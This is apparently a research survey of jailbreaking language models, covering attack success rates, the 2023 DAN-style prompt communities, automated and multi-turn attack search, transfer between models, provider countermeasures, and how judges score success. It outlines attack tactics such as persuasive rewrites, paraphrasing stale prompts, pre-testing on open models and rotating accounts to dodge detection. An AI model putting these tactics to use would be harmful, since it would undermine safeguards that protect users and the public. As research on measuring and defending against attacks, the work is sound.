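Success rates for multi-turn attacks of all kinds were very different from those for single prompts. The rate rose from 2.74% on single prompts to 24.68% in conversations for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but fell from 63.61% to 28.87% for Amazon's Nova Lite. Conley and Chang used different attacks in the two settings, so the extra turns can't account for all of these changes. The results are still a good reason not to judge a model by single prompts alone.

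A model's settings can also affect how often attacks succeed. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, and 43.47% with reasoning on.

Attacks in long conversations can succeed without gradual persuasion. In *ADVERSA*, three of the four successful attacks worked in the first round. Only the attack on GPT-5.2 clearly used the earlier exchange, by reframing the request after a firm refusal. Some of the advantage of longer conversations may come from having more attempts.

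### Unusual inputs and outputs

Encoding was one of the clearest weaknesses of early chatbots, including GPT-4 in Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests. Franco's fixed templates, which included encodings and ciphers, had near-zero success rates, so Anthropic seems to have largely fixed this weakness, though other companies may not have. Across the 15 models Conley and Chang tested, attacks that exploit how models process tokens succeeded 22.58% of the time, and a category they call soft paraphrase succeeded 29.21% of the time. None of Franco's templates translated the request into another language, so they don't show that translation has stopped working.

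Franco's templates also only partly cover constrained formats. They include an encyclopedia format, which was one of the six templates that almost always failed. But MITRE also lists data schemas, tables and code, which can leave a model less room to refuse than an article does.

Affirmation attacks rely on the opening of a reply to determine the rest, a weakness that Wei and colleagues found in GPT-4. The opening may matter less now. Franco read a random sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the replies began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then gave the harmful content anyway. The sample contained only persuasion attacks, so it doesn't show whether affirmation attacks still work on recent models.

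Long prompts can contain many examples of a model complying with harmful requests, or hide a harmful request in unrelated material. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of only 0.156, which was not statistically significant, between the length of prompts that people shared in 2023 and their success on GPT-3.5. But those prompts averaged 555 tokens, and many current models accept inputs hundreds of times longer, so the result is weak evidence about prompts of that length.

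Images and audio create a similar gap if the model can understand an input that a guard classifier can't. Franco's study and Conley and Chang's used only text attacks, so a low success rate in either isn't evidence that a model handles pictures or recordings safely. Conley and Chang also note that AILuminate, a widely used safety benchmark with more than 43,000 prompts, needs further development to cover multimodal inputs.

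### The public prompts of 2023

In the year after ChatGPT's release, people wrote jailbreak prompts by copying one that worked, changing it and posting the result. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts.

Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts belonged to amateurs, and 632 shared only once. Twenty-eight accounts shared prompts over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active, a Discord account, refined and posted 36 prompts over about 250 days, moving on to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as they appeared.

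Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 groups, most of them small. The earliest large group consisted of a prompt called DAN, short for "do anything now", and its close variants. The prompt instructed ChatGPT to play a character that had no rules. It appeared in the collection on 8 January 2023 and spread to other forums about a month later. Prompts in a later group added instructions to ignore what came before and false claims about the model's settings. They averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN group.

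Members of some Discord servers asked others not to post their jailbreak prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. By autumn 2023, websites had become the main place for sharing jailbreak prompts, and some users were packaging a prompt and a model together as a service.

#### How well they worked

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues chose five from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's policy restricted. They asked each question five times with each prompt, making 107,250 samples for each model.

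On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, jailbreak prompts had an average success rate of 68.5%, but the model answered 41.0% of the questions without one. Many of these were about political lobbying, legal opinions or financial advice, which the model rarely refused. The effect of the prompts is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where they raised the share answered from 5.3% to 51.7%.

The prompts worked almost as well on the June version. On the November version, their average success rate fell to 10.3%, while the rate for plain questions stayed at about 41%. Shen and colleagues then added harmless questions, including simple arithmetic, to prompts that had stopped working, and the model refused to answer. OpenAI had apparently trained the model to recognise the prompts, without making it less likely to answer the plain questions.

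That kind of protection is fragile. When Shen and colleagues paraphrased the prompts or added spelling mistakes, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to as high as 85.7%.

#### What became of them

The DAN group had stopped spreading by the end of October 2023. JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on prompts, is no longer maintained, but researchers now use its prompts to study defences. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined archived copies of the site with Shen and colleagues' collection and ordinary conversations. A detector they trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreak prompts, but nine months later it missed 5.5%, because people had changed what they wrote.

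Piet and colleagues found that retraining the detector every week on its own predictions kept the miss rate at 0.3%, compared with 4% without retraining. The prompts had evolved slowly enough for the detector to keep up. But the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and the secretive Discord users would be a harder test.

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest public jailbreak forum, which had more than 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. It had about 13,500 in Shen and colleagues' data. Some members moved to Discord, where outsiders can't see what they share as easily. X also announced terms of service, effective January 2026, that forbade jailbreaking and prompt injection aimed at its safety controls.

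### Attempt, score, revise

MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* describes an attacker who revises a prompt until it works consistently. In every search method, the attacker repeatedly tries a prompt, scores the response and uses the score to decide what to try next. The methods differ in who writes the prompts, what access to the model the attacker needs, how much the attacker learns from each failure and how many attempts the attacker can make for each request (the query budget).

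*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 34 published methods. Only six need the target model's weights. The other 28 can work with the kind of access a paying customer has, although three of these also use a substitute model that the attacker controls. Twenty-four of the 34 need repeated feedback from the target.

#### People

A person can revise a prompt using only the model's refusal. If the model refuses because of the request's purpose, the person gives a different purpose. If it refuses because of a particular detail, the person asks for something else first.

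Writing jailbreak prompts by hand takes imagination but little technical skill. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people with different kinds of expertise as they wrote jailbreak prompts, then used its findings to build a program that wrote them automatically. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The students produced 1,364 conversations with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each. That is about 42 prompts per person per hour, which is fast for a person but much slower than a computer could manage.

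#### Language models as attackers

An attacker can use another language model to write the prompts. This attacker model receives the target's reply, and often a score from a third model, then writes a new prompt. More elaborate versions develop several prompts at once and drop the weak ones.

The table shows how much these extra steps achieved in Franco's experiment. "Single rewrite" means that an attacker model wrote one persuasive version of the request without feedback. The other two automated methods could respond to the target's replies.

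| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Single rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Search over several prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The figures for repeated rewriting cover only some of the harmful requests, and the selection differs by model. The other rows cover the full set.

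Franco concluded that attacks which adapt to the target account for most of the remaining risk. This holds for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but feedback may not be the main reason. On both Fable models, just over half of the successes in the search over several prompts came at the first step, before the attacker had learned much. Writing a fresh prompt for each request and trying several may have mattered more than responding to refusals. On Fable 5.1, one attempt without feedback did nearly as well as the full search. *LJ-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for several Gemini models, where persuasion without feedback was almost as effective as repeated rewriting.

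Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under the longer search came from not responding. In the single-rewrite and search tests combined, Fable 5 returned no response to about 44% of prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that received a response, the search succeeded 9.74% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.13% on Opus 4.8. The single rewrite succeeded much less often on Fable 5 even when the model responded, at 0.69% compared with 3.07% on Opus 4.8.

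Fable 5.1 seems less resistant to persuasion than Fable 5, but the size of the difference is uncertain because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model, which may have written better prompts.

The attacker model can also distort the results by refusing to write attacks. In *ADVERSA*, it refused on three turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look somewhat safer than it was. Franco avoided this problem by using open models with their refusals removed.

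#### Optimised tokens

A third kind of search changes individual tokens. A program with the model's weights can get much more information from each attempt than a refusal alone would give. The result is often a string of characters that is meaningless to people.

Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that a program could find such strings using open models, and that some of them also worked on closed ones. Their method was historically important because it made jailbreaking an optimisation problem, but it takes computing power and expertise. Piet and colleagues left this kind of attack out of their main dataset partly because it was less common in real use. Meaningless strings can also be easier for a filter to detect than an ordinary paragraph.

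#### People against programs

In 2024, human red-teamers and six automated attacks tried to elicit the same 240 harmful behaviours from the same defended models. The humans succeeded more often, even when a success by any of the six attacks counted for the automated side. But the humans could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks produced single messages, so the comparison partly measured the benefit of extra turns. Attacker models have also improved a great deal since then.

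Programs can now try many more prompts than people can. Franco ran 15,652 attempts against each of the three models using two of the methods, with no human expert writing the prompts. Automation can still become expensive, and Franco abandoned repeated rewriting against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. People may still be better at inventing an approach that no program has tried, which programs can then copy and vary. In Shen and colleagues' test, for example, software paraphrased human-written prompts that had stopped working and made them effective again.

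### Why some prompts transfer

An attack transfers when a prompt developed on one model also works on another. Xu and colleagues measure this with a transfer ratio:

γ = η / α

Here α is the success rate on the original model and η is the success rate of the same prompts on the new one. A ratio of 1 means the prompts work equally well on both.

Shen and colleagues' data show why the ratio can mislead. People had written the prompts mainly for ChatGPT, where they succeeded 68.5% of the time on average. On Google's PaLM 2 they succeeded 55.5% of the time, for a ratio of 0.81. This ratio overstates how well the prompts transferred, because PaLM 2 answered 52.8% of the questions without any jailbreak prompt, so the prompts added less than three percentage points on average.

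The questions about illegal activity give much better evidence of transfer, because PaLM 2 usually refused to answer them without the prompts. The prompts raised its rate of answering from 12.7% to 49.3%, close to the 51.7% they reached on GPT-3.5.

Prompts in ordinary language can transfer between models because the models are trained on similar text and respond to similar stories, roles and excuses. Their developers also use similar kinds of refusal training, which can leave the same gaps. Vicuna, one of the open models in Shen and colleagues' tests, has a closer connection to ChatGPT. It was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers and acquired some of ChatGPT's tendency to refuse, and it could plausibly have acquired some of the same gaps.

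Optimised strings depend more on the details of a particular network, so there is less reason to expect them to work on other models. An attacker can make this more likely by developing a string on several models at once, since a string that works on all of them is more likely to exploit something they share.

A prompt that works on one model may well fail on another, even if the same company made both. Franco found that Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests such as phishing and ransomware, while Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests that a plausible professional purpose could excuse. These results suggest that transfer is limited, but they don't test it directly, because Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for each model.

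### What a defender can withhold

Every search depends on trying prompts and learning from the results, so a provider can make the search harder without improving the model's refusals.

A provider can give attackers less feedback by hiding token probabilities and the name of the rule or classifier that blocked a prompt. Naming the rule or classifier helps honest users rephrase a question, but it also shows attackers what to change. Token probabilities are even more useful to attackers because they can show that a failed prompt nearly worked. Hiding both would do little against a single persuasive rewrite, which needs no feedback, and would make over-refusal more frustrating for legitimate users.

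A provider can hinder attackers who need many tries by slowing an account down after several blocked requests or switching it to stricter settings. The early successes in Franco's tests suggest that this would stop only some attacks on a single request. It should be more useful against someone who needs answers to a long series of prohibited questions, because each new question is another chance to fail.

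These limits only work if the provider can tell that the attempts come from the same person. Suppose an attacker fails ten times before succeeding, and the provider notices one failed attempt in five. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten failures go unnoticed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But an attacker who can open a new account for every attempt loses only one account per detection. Identity checks, payment details and links between related accounts make this tactic harder, but they also reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

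An attacker can test prompts on an open model, where no provider is tracking failed attempts, and try only the most promising ones on the real target. If those prompts transfer poorly, the attacker has to do more of the search on the target, where the provider can see it.

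## How do evaluators decide whether an attack succeeded?

Before anyone can calculate an attack success rate, a judge has to decide which responses count as successes. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The decision can be difficult because a model can comply with a prohibited request and still give the attacker nothing useful, for example if its answer is vague, false or about something else.

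*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One attack translated the requests into less widely spoken languages and translated the replies back into English. It had the highest success rate of the eight (144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%) when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but the lowest (four cases, or 2.7%) when the criteria also considered whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, the model returned one clumsy sentence restating the request.

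Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had encountered the same problem two years earlier in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried to reproduce a translation attack with a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4, but the answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent.

### Four standards of success

Under the loosest standard, an attack succeeds if a program finds no refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", in the response. This check takes little compute and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it counts gibberish as a success and answers that apologise before complying as failures. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a judge of this kind correctly classified only 45.2% of responses that began with a refusal and then did what the request asked.

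A stricter test is whether the response is harmful. Moderation classifiers check this, often without considering what the user wanted. They may therefore flag abusive text that doesn't help a user forge a passport, or miss useful forgery instructions because they are politely worded. Souly and colleagues compared scores from OpenAI's moderation tool with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. For responses that the human labellers had rated at least partly harmful, the tool's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.76 on average.

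An even stricter test is whether the response answers the request. HarmBench uses this test and counts a clear attempt as a success, so a malicious program with a bug still qualifies. This makes sense for testing safeguards, because they have failed if the model agrees to write malware, even if it writes it badly. The test is less useful for estimating how dangerous the response is.

The strictest standard requires the answer to be accurate and specific enough to help. Most automated judges only approximate this. They can assess whether instructions are detailed and sound plausible, but false instructions can also be detailed and sound plausible.

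The reply that only restated the request for a letter passes the first standard because it contains no apology. It might pass the second because it repeats the harmful wording. It fails the third and fourth because it contains no letter. A complete but false set of instructions would fail only the fourth.

Real judges don't always follow this order, so one judge's results can't be converted into another's at a fixed rate. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It accepted 94 of the 150 translation attacks, far more than the judge that checked for specific and convincing answers. But it accepted no attempts from an attack that wrapped requests in layers of fiction, while the other judge accepted 56.

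### How the standard tests work

A standard test combines a set of harmful requests with a judge, so researchers can compare attacks or models without having to create their own requests and judge. Three tests from 2024 appear often in the literature.

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, including 110 that involve images and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues drew on AI companies' usage policies and removed requests that many people would make for good reasons. They also included 100 requests that depend on supplied background material, to test for help that a search engine couldn't easily provide. One researcher searched for answers to 20 of these requests, spending ten minutes on each, and found none, but found answers for half of a sample from AdvBench, an older and widely used set.

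HarmBench uses a version of Llama 2 13B, trained on GPT-4's verdicts, to judge responses to most requests. This judge agreed with human labels 93.19% of the time, compared with 69.93% for the older refusal-based rule. The researchers trained a separate judge for people developing attacks, because tuning an attack against the official judge might produce one that fools it. For copyright requests, HarmBench instead compares chunks of the output with the original text.

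JailbreakBench focuses on making results reproducible. It fixes the requests, the settings and the attacker's level of access, and requires researchers to publish the attacks they submit (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Its judge is a general-purpose language model that gives a single overall verdict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared this judge with five others on two sets of human-labelled responses. On the harder set, the judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it called successes were successes.

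StrongREJECT was a response to the problem of empty jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests that leading models refused and that had checkable answers. Their judge, a language model following written instructions, decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

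"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores zero. A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, and scores 0.5.

Five hired labellers rated responses to 60 of the requests, giving Souly and colleagues 1,361 labelled examples. On the same scale from 0 to 1, refusal matching overstated success by an average of 0.484, compared with 0.012 for StrongREJECT and 0.013 for HarmBench's judge. The typical error on a single response was 0.077 for StrongREJECT and 0.090 for HarmBench's judge.

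#### How much room the tests have left

Testers now learn little from using StrongREJECT's requests without an attack. It includes only requests that leading models already refused in 2024, so a low score is expected. Choosing the best of 37 attacks for each request raised the average score to between 0.95 and 0.99 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The result therefore depends heavily on which attacks the tester uses, and many published attacks are becoming less effective. For example, Franco's fixed templates almost never worked on recent Anthropic models.

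Publishing a test also makes it easier to defeat, because a developer can train a model on the requests, or tune it against the judge, without making it safer elsewhere. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tried to avoid this in its 2026 benchmark by keeping its attack prompts secret. Maple and colleagues tried about 12,000 requests on 12 models. They looked for requests that at least two models answered unsafely but most handled safely, and reviewers chose 264 of these.

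They then tested eight open-weight models. The judge classified 11.08% of responses to the plain requests as unsafe, and 18.65% when the requests came with an attack. But Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. These models may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't read. The benchmark can't yet distinguish between these explanations, which makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer.

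### JailMeter

Attacks often leave clutter in the response, such as a character's banter, a page of story or unnecessary code. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing it before judging what is left.

JailMeter uses five copies of GPT-4o-mini, each with its own task. One divides the response into units of meaning, and another picks out those that bear on the original question. Two more check this selection, one for whether it answers the question and the other for unnecessary material. Their comments go back to the copy that made the selection, which tries again. A formula tracks whether the selection is improving:

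quality = relevance − β × (1 − conciseness)

Relevance and conciseness are scored from 0 to 1. β controls the penalty for clutter, and the researchers recommend setting it to 0.5. When quality stops rising or the process reaches a set limit, the fifth copy judges whether the attack succeeded. It receives only the question and the selected evidence, and it counts the attack as a success only if the evidence captures the harmful intent and answers the question completely.

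To test the method, Huang and colleagues wrote 60 malicious questions and put them to GPT-4o-mini using 11 published attacks. They removed the refusals, which are easy to judge, and labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand. Three people independently labelled a sample of 100, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

JailMeter was right on 97.27% of the 330 responses. The table compares it with a smaller model trained to imitate it and with eight judges from earlier work. Precision is the share of claimed successes that were real, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge found.

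| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% |
| JailMeter, small version | 95.15% | 88.00% | 90.41% |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% |
| HarmBench's trained judge | 80.30% | 53.45% | 84.93% |
| HarmBench instructions | 79.70% | 52.68% | 80.82% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.88% | 0% | 0% |
| Score for breaking OpenAI's policy | 75.15% | 46.09% | 72.60% |
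| Shen and colleagues' yes-or-no question | 70.59% | 0% | 0% |
| Score for harm and compliance | 69.39% | 39.86% | 75.34% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% |

Accuracy is misleading here because only 73 of the 330 responses were successes. A judge that labeled every response a failure would be 77.88% accurate, the same as the method using Llama Guard, Meta's guard classifier. JailbreakRadar erred in the opposite direction by giving credit for partial information or mere willingness to help, so it found nearly every real success but also labeled many failures as successes.

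The cleaning process seems to help. The final verdict step alone was 87.88% accurate. Adding one round of evidence selection raised this to 90.91%, and repeated feedback raised it further. Using the small version as judge, Huang and colleagues also tested the attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and several did much worse than their inventors had reported. In some cases, the attack had changed the question so much that the model answered a different one.

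#### Does the result hold up?

JailMeter handles only text, and an attacker could try to fool it as well as the target model. It needs about ten model calls and 54 seconds per response, although the small version needs one call and 19 seconds.

Its dependence on GPT-4o-mini is a bigger concern. Accuracy fell to 92.00% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 91.21% with GPT-4o and 79.39% with a small Qwen model. GPT-4o was a less accurate judge than GPT-4o-mini even though it is the stronger model. Huang and colleagues compared the judges on the same 330 responses, all from GPT-4o-mini, so the headline figure may partly reflect how well the judge suits this set.

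Mu's independent comparison supports that suspicion. Mu ran the five judges that need a general-purpose language model on the same open Qwen model, with its refusals removed so that it would grade harmful text. JADES, which divides a harmful question into weighted parts and scores the answer to each, came first on JailMeter's own data with 95.2% accuracy. StrongREJECT came second with 93.0% and HarmBench came third. JailMeter was not in the top three.

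StrongREJECT's instructions were only 80.89% accurate in Huang and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, and with GPT-5.1 they identified no successful attacks. So a claim that one judge is better than another applies to a set of instructions combined with a particular model. Anyone who changes the model needs to check the judge against human labels again.

### What judging errors do to the success rate

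A judge can be right nearly all the time and still produce a badly misleading success rate, especially when few attacks succeed.

Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 20 real successes, a rate of 2%. The judge correctly labels 95% of the successes, or 19, but also labels 5% of the 980 failures, or 49, as successes. The reported total is 68 successes, or 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of those reported successes are false.

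If the judge's error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Here the true-positive rate is 95% and the false-positive rate is 5%, so the formula gives (6.8% − 5%) / (95% − 5%), which is 2%. The formula corrects only the total. To find which of the 68 responses were real successes, someone has to read them, which is often practical when the number is this small.

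At low success rates, a small error in the judge's estimated false-positive rate can change the corrected result substantially. If the false-positive rate were really 6%, the same 6.8% would imply a true success rate of about 0.9%, and if it were 4%, about 3.1%. An error of one percentage point is easy to make, because a 5% estimate from 200 hand-labelled failures has a standard error of about 1.5 points from random variation alone. The formula also becomes unstable as the two rates in the denominator approach each other, and if they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

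Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. The MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of violating responses in its calibration data and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. Applying those rates to the 18.65% it reported under attack gives:

(18.65% − 37.9%) / (83.6% − 37.9%) ≈ −42%

A judge that flags 37.9% of acceptable responses should report violations at about that rate even if every attack fails. The most plausible explanation for the negative result is that the judge's error rates on the benchmark differed from those on the 859 calibration responses, perhaps because the benchmark contained more clear refusals. Setting the result to zero would hide this mismatch without fixing it. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. That may be too generous, because they also acknowledge that the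 judge's errors may vary between models and attacks.

Using several judges can reduce false positives. Franco, for example, required four out of five to agree. If five judges each had a 5% false-positive rate and made unrelated mistakes, at least four would label the same failed attack a success only about three times in 100,000. The benefit would be smaller if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

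### The jailbreak tax

Even a perfect judgment of whether a response answers the request doesn't show whether the attack made the answer worse. Souly and colleagues tested for this effect by giving 37 kinds of attack prompt to Dolphin, a model trained without safety refusals, and by applying the same attacks to harmless general-knowledge questions put to GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

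Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the effect on questions with known answers. They used system prompts or additional training to make Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then attacked those refusals. This let them compare the attacked model's answers with those of the same model before it learned to refuse. They counted only cases where the attack produced an answer, and defined the tax as:

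jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after attack) / original accuracy

The largest tax was 92%, for an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, so a tax of about that size would leave it solving around 8%.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards by rewriting harmless arithmetic problems to involve subjects such as bombs. Haiku refused 92.8% of them. To rule out failures caused by the strange wording itself, the researchers wrote matching versions about harmless subjects such as unicorns and kept only the problems whose harmless version Haiku could solve. Some attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

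The loss of accuracy depended mostly on the attack. Directly cancelling the instruction to refuse didn't reduce the Llama model's accuracy, so its ability was intact and the other attacks caused the losses. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, though it worked less than 20% of the time in one biology test. Llama 3.1 405B lost about as much accuracy as the smaller models, and harder mathematics didn't consistently increase the loss.

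AgentHarm, a 2024 test of models carrying out tasks with tools, however, found little loss of ability, although it used only one attack. Huang and colleagues later objected that biology and mathematics questions may not represent real malicious requests. The models Nikolić and colleagues tested are also now old. The possible loss of ability is a good reason to check the quality of an answer, but it is a poor safeguard because an attacker can choose a method that reduces ability very little.

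### Checking dangerous answers without publishing them

The best way to assess instructions for a weapon would be to ask an expert whether they would work. But experts are scarce, and each additional grader exposes the material to another person. Even an expert may find it hard to judge a design without testing it, and nobody should test it.

A rubric lets evaluators use expert knowledge without having an expert grade every answer. Specialists can decide in advance what a useful answer would have to contain, and other people or models can then check for those points. GuidedBench, a 2025 test, has separate written guidelines for each question.

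MLCommons uses a more general rubric with two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. A response that praises a crime but gives no practical help can therefore be a violation, so enablement is more relevant for estimating what an attacker gained.

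Nine reviewers applied this rubric to 40 responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was a violation, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement, so they agreed more on whether a response was unacceptable than on why. One person labelled the rest of the calibration set, so it is unknown how much reviewers would have disagreed on the harder cases.

MLCommons publishes the rubric and the judge's error rates but withholds the attack prompts and the details of the judge. Authorised auditors and researchers can inspect the full records under controlled conditions. For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons publishes only results combined across models, so attackers can't use them to identify the weakest model.

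Evaluators can keep less secret when they test attacks on harmless proxy tasks. StrongREJECT's requests sound harmful, but Souly and colleagues chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so publishing the answers would reveal little. Nikolić and colleagues use mathematics problems, which are safer still, and a program can check the answers without an expert.

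However, a correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't prove that the same attack would produce a working weapon design. To test harmful abilities more directly, Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models that lack refusal training. Researchers could then compare an attacked model with an unrestricted one on harmful tasks whose results they can check reliably, such as some cybersecurity tasks.

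## What does an attack success rate tell you?

An attack success rate (ASR) would be hard to interpret on its own even if the judge never made a mistake, because it also depends on the requests, the target's setup and the number of tries the attacker gets.

### Five ingredients

To calculate an ASR, a tester needs a set of n requests, an attack, a target configuration, a judge, and a query budget of k tries per request. The target configuration includes the model, its system prompt, its generation settings and the safeguards in use. Then:

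ASR(k) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge accepts at least one of the k responses to request i, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tester tries each of ten requests five times and gets one harmful response to each of three requests. The ASR is 30%, although 47 of the 50 responses were harmless.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the usual ASR therefore counts the attacker's goals, not individual attacks. Some reports count attempts instead, which can give a very different number from the same data. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8. If each of the 80 harmful answers was to a different request, the templates succeeded on 1.0% of the requests.

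The target's configuration can matter even more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports different attack success rates for the same model in different settings, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The attacks were prompt injections, but success rates are calculated the same way for jailbreaks. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

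### From one try to many

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. That gives:

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding within ten tries and a 63% chance within 100.

The formula applies to a single request. It gives the wrong answer if a tester first averages p over many requests. For example, if 90 of 100 requests succeed with probability 0.001 per try and the other ten with probability 0.5, the average probability is about 5.1%. The table compares the true ASR with the prediction from that average.

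| Tries per request | True ASR | Prediction from the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 66.9% | 100% |

After ten tries, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded, so more tries at them barely raise the success rate, and few of the hard requests have succeeded. Predicting from the average treats all 100 requests as moderately easy. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, this overestimates the success rate for any budget of more than one try.

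Measured success rates also rise with repeated attempts. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

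A tester can make the opposite mistake by estimating p separately for each request and treating an estimate of zero as proof that the request can never succeed. In the example above, 100 tries at each request would produce no successes on about 81 of the 90 hard ones. The tester would then forecast a rate of about 19% for 1,000 tries, when the true rate is 67%.

A single response is also a noisy test of a prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measured how much the judge's score varied when a model answered the same prompt ten times. For most prompts the score didn't vary, but for nearly one in five it ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest.

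### How fast the rate grows

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) measured how attack success grows with the number of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when asked once in plain words. When the requests were repeated with variations, the rate reached 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. The researchers read every response that their automated judge had flagged as successful, so false positives can't explain much of the increase.

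For many of the models they tested, the results fitted a power law, with constants a and b that depend on the model:

−log ASR(k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

This was puzzling because the chance that all k tries at a single request fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) showed how both can be true. After k tries, nearly all requests with p well above 1/k have succeeded at least once, and nearly all those with p well below 1/k have not. The share of requests that have never succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If the distribution of p near zero follows a power law, so does that share.

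They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the results implies that many requests have a very small chance of success on each try. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many tries only halves the share of requests that haven't yet succeeded. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the pattern in Hughes and colleagues' data. Every request eventually succeeded against it within the number of tries allowed, so there were no very hard requests left to slow the growth in the success rate.

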